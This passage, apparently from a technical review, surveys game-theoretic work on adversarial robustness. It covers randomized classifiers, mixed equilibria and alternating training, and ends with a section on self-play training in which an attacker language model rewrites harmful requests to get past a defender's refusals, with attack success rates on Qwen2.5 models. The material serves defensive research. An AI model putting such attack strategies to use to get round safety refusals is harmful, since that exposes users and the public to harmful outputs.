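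Researchers returned to the question of equilibria around 2019. Two of the main papers cite older work, Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg game and the randomized prediction games of Rota Bulò and colleagues, and describe these games as restricted versions of the problem.

### Why a fixed classifier may not be stable

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues studied a two-class classification game in which the adversary can move each input by a distance of up to ε. The learner can use the sign of any continuous function as its classifier, and its loss is its error rate.

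If the adversary isn't penalized for moving inputs, an equilibrium can exist. Suppose the two classes form equal bell curves centered at −2 and 2, with the boundary at 0. An adversary that shifts every example by 0.5 toward the other class moves the centers to −1.5 and 1.5, and 0 is still the best boundary. But this adversary also moves examples that cannot cross the boundary and examples that the classifier already gets wrong. Pinot and colleagues considered this unrealistic and added a small penalty, proportional to either the share of examples moved or the average distance moved. They proved that with either penalty, the game has no equilibrium in fixed choices.

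The proof uses a narrow strip on the positive side of the classifier's boundary. The adversary moves the positive examples out of the strip, because each error is worth more than the penalty. It leaves the negative examples there, since the classifier already misclassifies them. The strip then contains only negative examples, so the learner would do better to label it negative. Therefore, no classifier is a best reply to the best attack on it. The argument assumes that examples of both classes occur everywhere, so it does not cover well-separated classes.

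Pinot and colleagues conclude that no deterministic defense can withstand every attack. Their theorem is about stability, however, and doesn't rule out a fixed classifier with the lowest worst-case error, which is all a learner who moves first needs.

They also proved that randomizing helps the learner. Let λ be the penalty for moving an example, as a fraction of the value of an error. The learner uses its original classifier with probability α and otherwise uses the best reply to the attack on that classifier. If α is larger than both λ and 1 − λ, the adversary's best payoff falls. The learner gains on negative examples that lie in the strip or that the adversary moves there, because the mixture now gets them wrong only with probability α. The gain per example is 1 − α, which is less than λ, so the guarantee is weak when λ is small.

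In tests on CIFAR-10, a mixture of two networks was 55% accurate under attack, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training. This gap probably overstates the benefit of the mixture, because the attack can hardly have hurt the second network, even though that network had no adversarial training of its own. The mixture used its first network 80% of the time, and that network alone was 46% accurate under attack. An attack that ignored the second network would therefore leave the mixture at most 57% accurate (0.8 × 46% + 20%), which is close to the reported 55%.

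### Randomizing on both sides

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let the adversary randomize too. In their introductory example, half of the points are at 0 and have label −1. A quarter are at −1 and a quarter at 1, all with label +1. The adversary can move any point by up to 1. One classifier labels only points below −1/2 as positive, and the other only points above 1/2.

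Either classifier alone is always wrong under attack. A learner that tosses a coin between them is wrong 3/4 of the time, because an example moved from 0 to 1 or −1 fools only one of the two. If the adversary always moves those examples to 1, the learner can switch to the first classifier and cut its error to 1/2. If the adversary also tosses a coin, neither side can gain by deviating. (A classifier that always answers −1 would have an error of only 1/2, so the example works only if the learner has no other choices.)

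The general theorem states that

min over μ of max over Q of L(μ, Q) = max over Q of min over μ of L(μ, Q),

where μ is the learner's probability distribution over classifiers, Q is a distribution of altered data that the adversary can produce, and L is the average loss. As in von Neumann's theorem for finite games, it makes no difference who commits first if both commit only to probabilities. The loss must be bounded and meet a mild continuity condition, which the error rate of an ordinary network satisfies.

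The proof works because randomizing over networks provides the convexity that individual networks lack. Averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one, but choosing between them by a coin toss gives an expected loss equal to the average of their losses. L is therefore linear in μ and, for the same reason, in Q. The adversary's possible distributions also form a compact convex set, so a minimax theorem by Ky Fan applies.

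An exact equilibrium requires that some μ attain the minimum. This is certain if the learner chooses among finitely many classifiers. Otherwise, the theorem guarantees only approximate equilibria, in which the learner comes arbitrarily close to the minimum.

Meunier and colleagues also show that a fixed classifier is enough when the loss is convex in the parameters, as it is for a linear classifier with the hinge loss. This explains why the older worst-case models did not need randomization. Meunier and colleagues consider the result of limited use because they believe no convex loss is a good substitute for the error rate under attack.

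The theorem does not provide a way to compute the equilibrium, and finding the worst attack on a mixture is usually NP-hard. Meunier and colleagues therefore used gradient attacks and alternated between training the networks and adjusting their probabilities. On CIFAR-10, mixtures were just over one percentage point more accurate under attack than a single network. Training two networks this way took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training, and training four took twelve times as long.

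*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) avoids the difficulty by limiting the game to a list of known attacks and defenses. The game then fits in a table, and linear programming finds its equilibrium in polynomial time. The solution gives no protection against an attack missing from the list.

### A linear game in which taking turns fails

Even when an equilibrium exists, alternating training may not reach it. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues proved this in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) for a linear classifier with hinge loss and a squared-weight penalty. In their game, the adversary can shift each feature by up to ε, and each side in turn makes its best reply to the other's last move.

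In their example, one feature equals the correct label 70% of the time. About 2,000 weak features are each normally distributed with standard deviation 0.01 and a mean of 0.01 for class +1 and −0.01 for class −1. Each weak feature has the right sign about 84% of the time, and together they identify the class almost perfectly. But with ε = 0.02, the adversary can shift the mean of every weak feature to the opposite sign. The table shows class +1, and class −1 is symmetric.

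| Round | Adversary's shift | Mean of each weak feature | Learner's weights on them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0.01 | Positive |
| 1 | −0.02 | −0.01 | Negative |
| 2 | +0.02 | 0.03 | Positive |
| 3 | −0.02 | −0.01 | Negative |
| Equilibrium | −0.01 | 0 | Zero |

The adversary pushes against the current weights, the learner reverses those weights, and the cycle never ends. At the equilibrium, the adversary shifts the weak features by only half of what it could. Their means are then zero, so the learner ignores them, and the adversary cannot gain by shifting them differently. Balcan and colleagues proved that every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives no weight to any feature the adversary can push past zero.

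In a simulation, alternating training produced a classifier that was 100% accurate on unaltered data and 0% accurate under attack. The alternative is to minimize a loss that includes the worst-case formula, as robust optimization had done for interval data in 2003. A weak feature with weight w then adds at most 0.01|w| − 0.02|w| to the average worst-case margin. Because this amount is negative, the learner avoids the feature. The resulting classifier was 70% accurate with or without an attack.

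This equilibrium does not contradict the result of Pinot and colleagues, who penalize the adversary for moving examples. Here, the adversary can move examples without penalty, and the learner minimizes the hinge loss instead of the error rate.

The failure is also less worrying for ordinary adversarial training, which updates the weights only once per attack. Balcan and colleagues tested a linear classifier on the digits 0 and 1. With one gradient step per attack, alternating training was about as robust as the exact method. With two steps, its accuracy under attack fell by 10 percentage points, and with three, by almost 20. The main danger is therefore training too long against an attack that the adversary will soon replace.

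### Causing errors instead of raising the loss

In most adversarial training, the learner minimizes the cross-entropy loss and the adversary maximizes it. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and it is used in place of the error rate, which has no useful gradient. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this substitution is sound for the learner but not for the adversary. The loss, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so the learner limits the error by lowering the loss, but the adversary can raise the loss without causing an error.

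Suppose there are ten classes and the adversary can choose between two altered images. For the first, the network gives the correct class a probability of 11%, one other class 9% and the remaining eight 10% each, so it classifies the image correctly with a loss of −log 0.11, or about 2.2. For the second, it gives the correct class 49% and a wrong class 51%, so it misclassifies the image with a loss of only about 0.7. An adversary that maximizes the loss picks the first image and causes no error.

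This cannot happen with two classes, because the loss rises exactly when the margin falls. The older spam models with a separate budget for each message therefore did not have this problem.

Robey and colleagues give the adversary a different objective in a bilevel problem. For each wrong class j, it looks for the alteration that maximizes

score of class j − score of the correct class,

and it then uses the alteration with the largest difference. If the largest possible difference is positive, the altered image causes an error. If it is negative, no allowed change can. The learner still minimizes cross-entropy on the altered images. In practice the adversary uses gradient steps, which can miss the maximum, and needs a separate search for each wrong class. Because the two players now have different objectives, Danskin's theorem no longer justifies treating the altered image as fixed while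 updating the weights, but the algorithm does so anyway.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks trained with ten attack steps. The attack in the last two columns takes 40 steps and maximizes cross-entropy. "Best" is the version of the network that did best on held-out data during training, and "final" is the version at the end.

| Adversary's objective in training | No attack, best | Under attack, best | Under attack, final |
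| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 83.7% | 45.9% | 39.5% |
| Difference in scores | 85.4% | 45.2% | 45.0% |

The new objective prevented robust overfitting, the decline in accuracy under attack that often sets in late in adversarial training. But training with the old objective and stopping at the right time worked almost as well. Although the theoretical flaw is real, correcting it did little to raise the best accuracy these networks could reach.

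When used to test networks, the method gave results within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and took far fewer steps. An existing attack that targets particular wrong classes did equally well.

Brückner and colleagues gave each player its own objective because a spammer's real interests are not the exact opposite of the filter's. Robey and colleagues assume that the players' real interests are exact opposites and that only their surrogate objectives differ, so their argument gives no reason to expect a milder opponent.

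### Language models that attack and defend

Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for wordings that get around the refusals. The usual defense is to collect successful attacks and train the model on them, much as spam filters were trained on earlier mail. In 2025, two groups instead trained an attacking model and a defending model together using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its outputs.

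Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, formulated a zero-sum game in which an attacker rewrites a request, a defender answers, and a reward model scores the exchange between −1 and 1. The defender maximizes the score and the attacker minimizes it. By their theorem, the defender's answer to any prompt at a Nash equilibrium scores at least 0, which they count as safe.

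The theorem assumes that a plain refusal scores 0. A defender can therefore get 0 by refusing everything, so its equilibrium score cannot be lower. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would do better by switching to it, so the two players would not be at an equilibrium.

This guarantees only the average score of the answers to a prompt, as *MAGIC* (2026) points out. A defender that scores 1 nine times out of ten and −1 the tenth time averages 0.8, which is above 0, but one in ten of its answers is harmful. For a game with sequential moves, *MAGIC* has a theorem that covers every answer the defender might give at equilibrium.

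The training also differs from the game in the theorem. One model plays both roles with the same weights. The defender gains reward for refusing a harmful request and loses reward for refusing a harmless one. The attacker gets an extra reward for preserving the intent of the original request, with no matching loss for the defender, so the game is not strictly zero-sum.

Liu and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models, against automated attacks that adapt to the model's answers or internals. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded before and after training.

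| Model size (parameters) | Conversation over several turns | Repeated rewriting of one prompt | Automated optimization of a prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
| 7 billion | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |
| 14 billion | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

Training helped in every case, but the models were still far from the safe equilibrium in the theorem. The evidence for letting the attacker adapt is stronger. On a set of disguised harmful requests, the largest model gave harmful answers to 74% before training, 51% after training on fixed attacks and 37% after self-play.

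Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that the game should not be zero-sum. Their defender should help with harmless requests and answer harmful ones with safe, related information. Gibberish does neither, so an attacker with exactly the opposite goal would succeed by eliciting it, which is easy and teaches the defender little. Their attacker's goal is instead to make the defender help with harmful requests and deflect harmless ones, so it has to make one kind of request look like the other. The two roles use separate models, and a judge compares pairs of answers because language models are better at comparing answers than at scoring them consistently.

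Each player is also penalized for departing from its original model. Paulus and colleagues use this penalty to argue that the game has a unique equilibrium. The defender sees the prompt before answering, so it can choose its best answer to each prompt separately, whatever the attacker's strategy. The penalty makes that choice unique, and the attacker's best reply is then unique too.

The argument assumes that the probability of each answer to each prompt can be chosen separately, but in a real network, changing the answer to one prompt also changes the answers to others. The argument also assumes that the right answer to a prompt does not depend on the attacker's original request, which the defender cannot see.

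The penalty limits how safe the equilibrium can be. If R is the reward for an answer and β is the strength of the penalty, the defender does best by multiplying the original probability of each answer by exp(R/β) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose the original model gives a safe and a harmful answer equally often, with rewards of 1 and 0. At β = 0.5, the equilibrium defender still gives the harmful answer about 12% of the time. A smaller β reduces this share but never to zero, so a unique equilibrium may still be unsafe.

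Paulus and colleagues report that their defender was more helpful and more resistant to attack, with state-of-the-art results on HarmBench, a standard safety test. They changed the attacker's goal, the judge and the sharing of weights together, so the comparison with the zero-sum method does not show how much of the gain comes from dropping the zero-sum assumption. They chose the attacker's goal because it produces attacks from which the defender can learn, not to describe what real opponents want, as the senders' costs in the spam games were meant to do.
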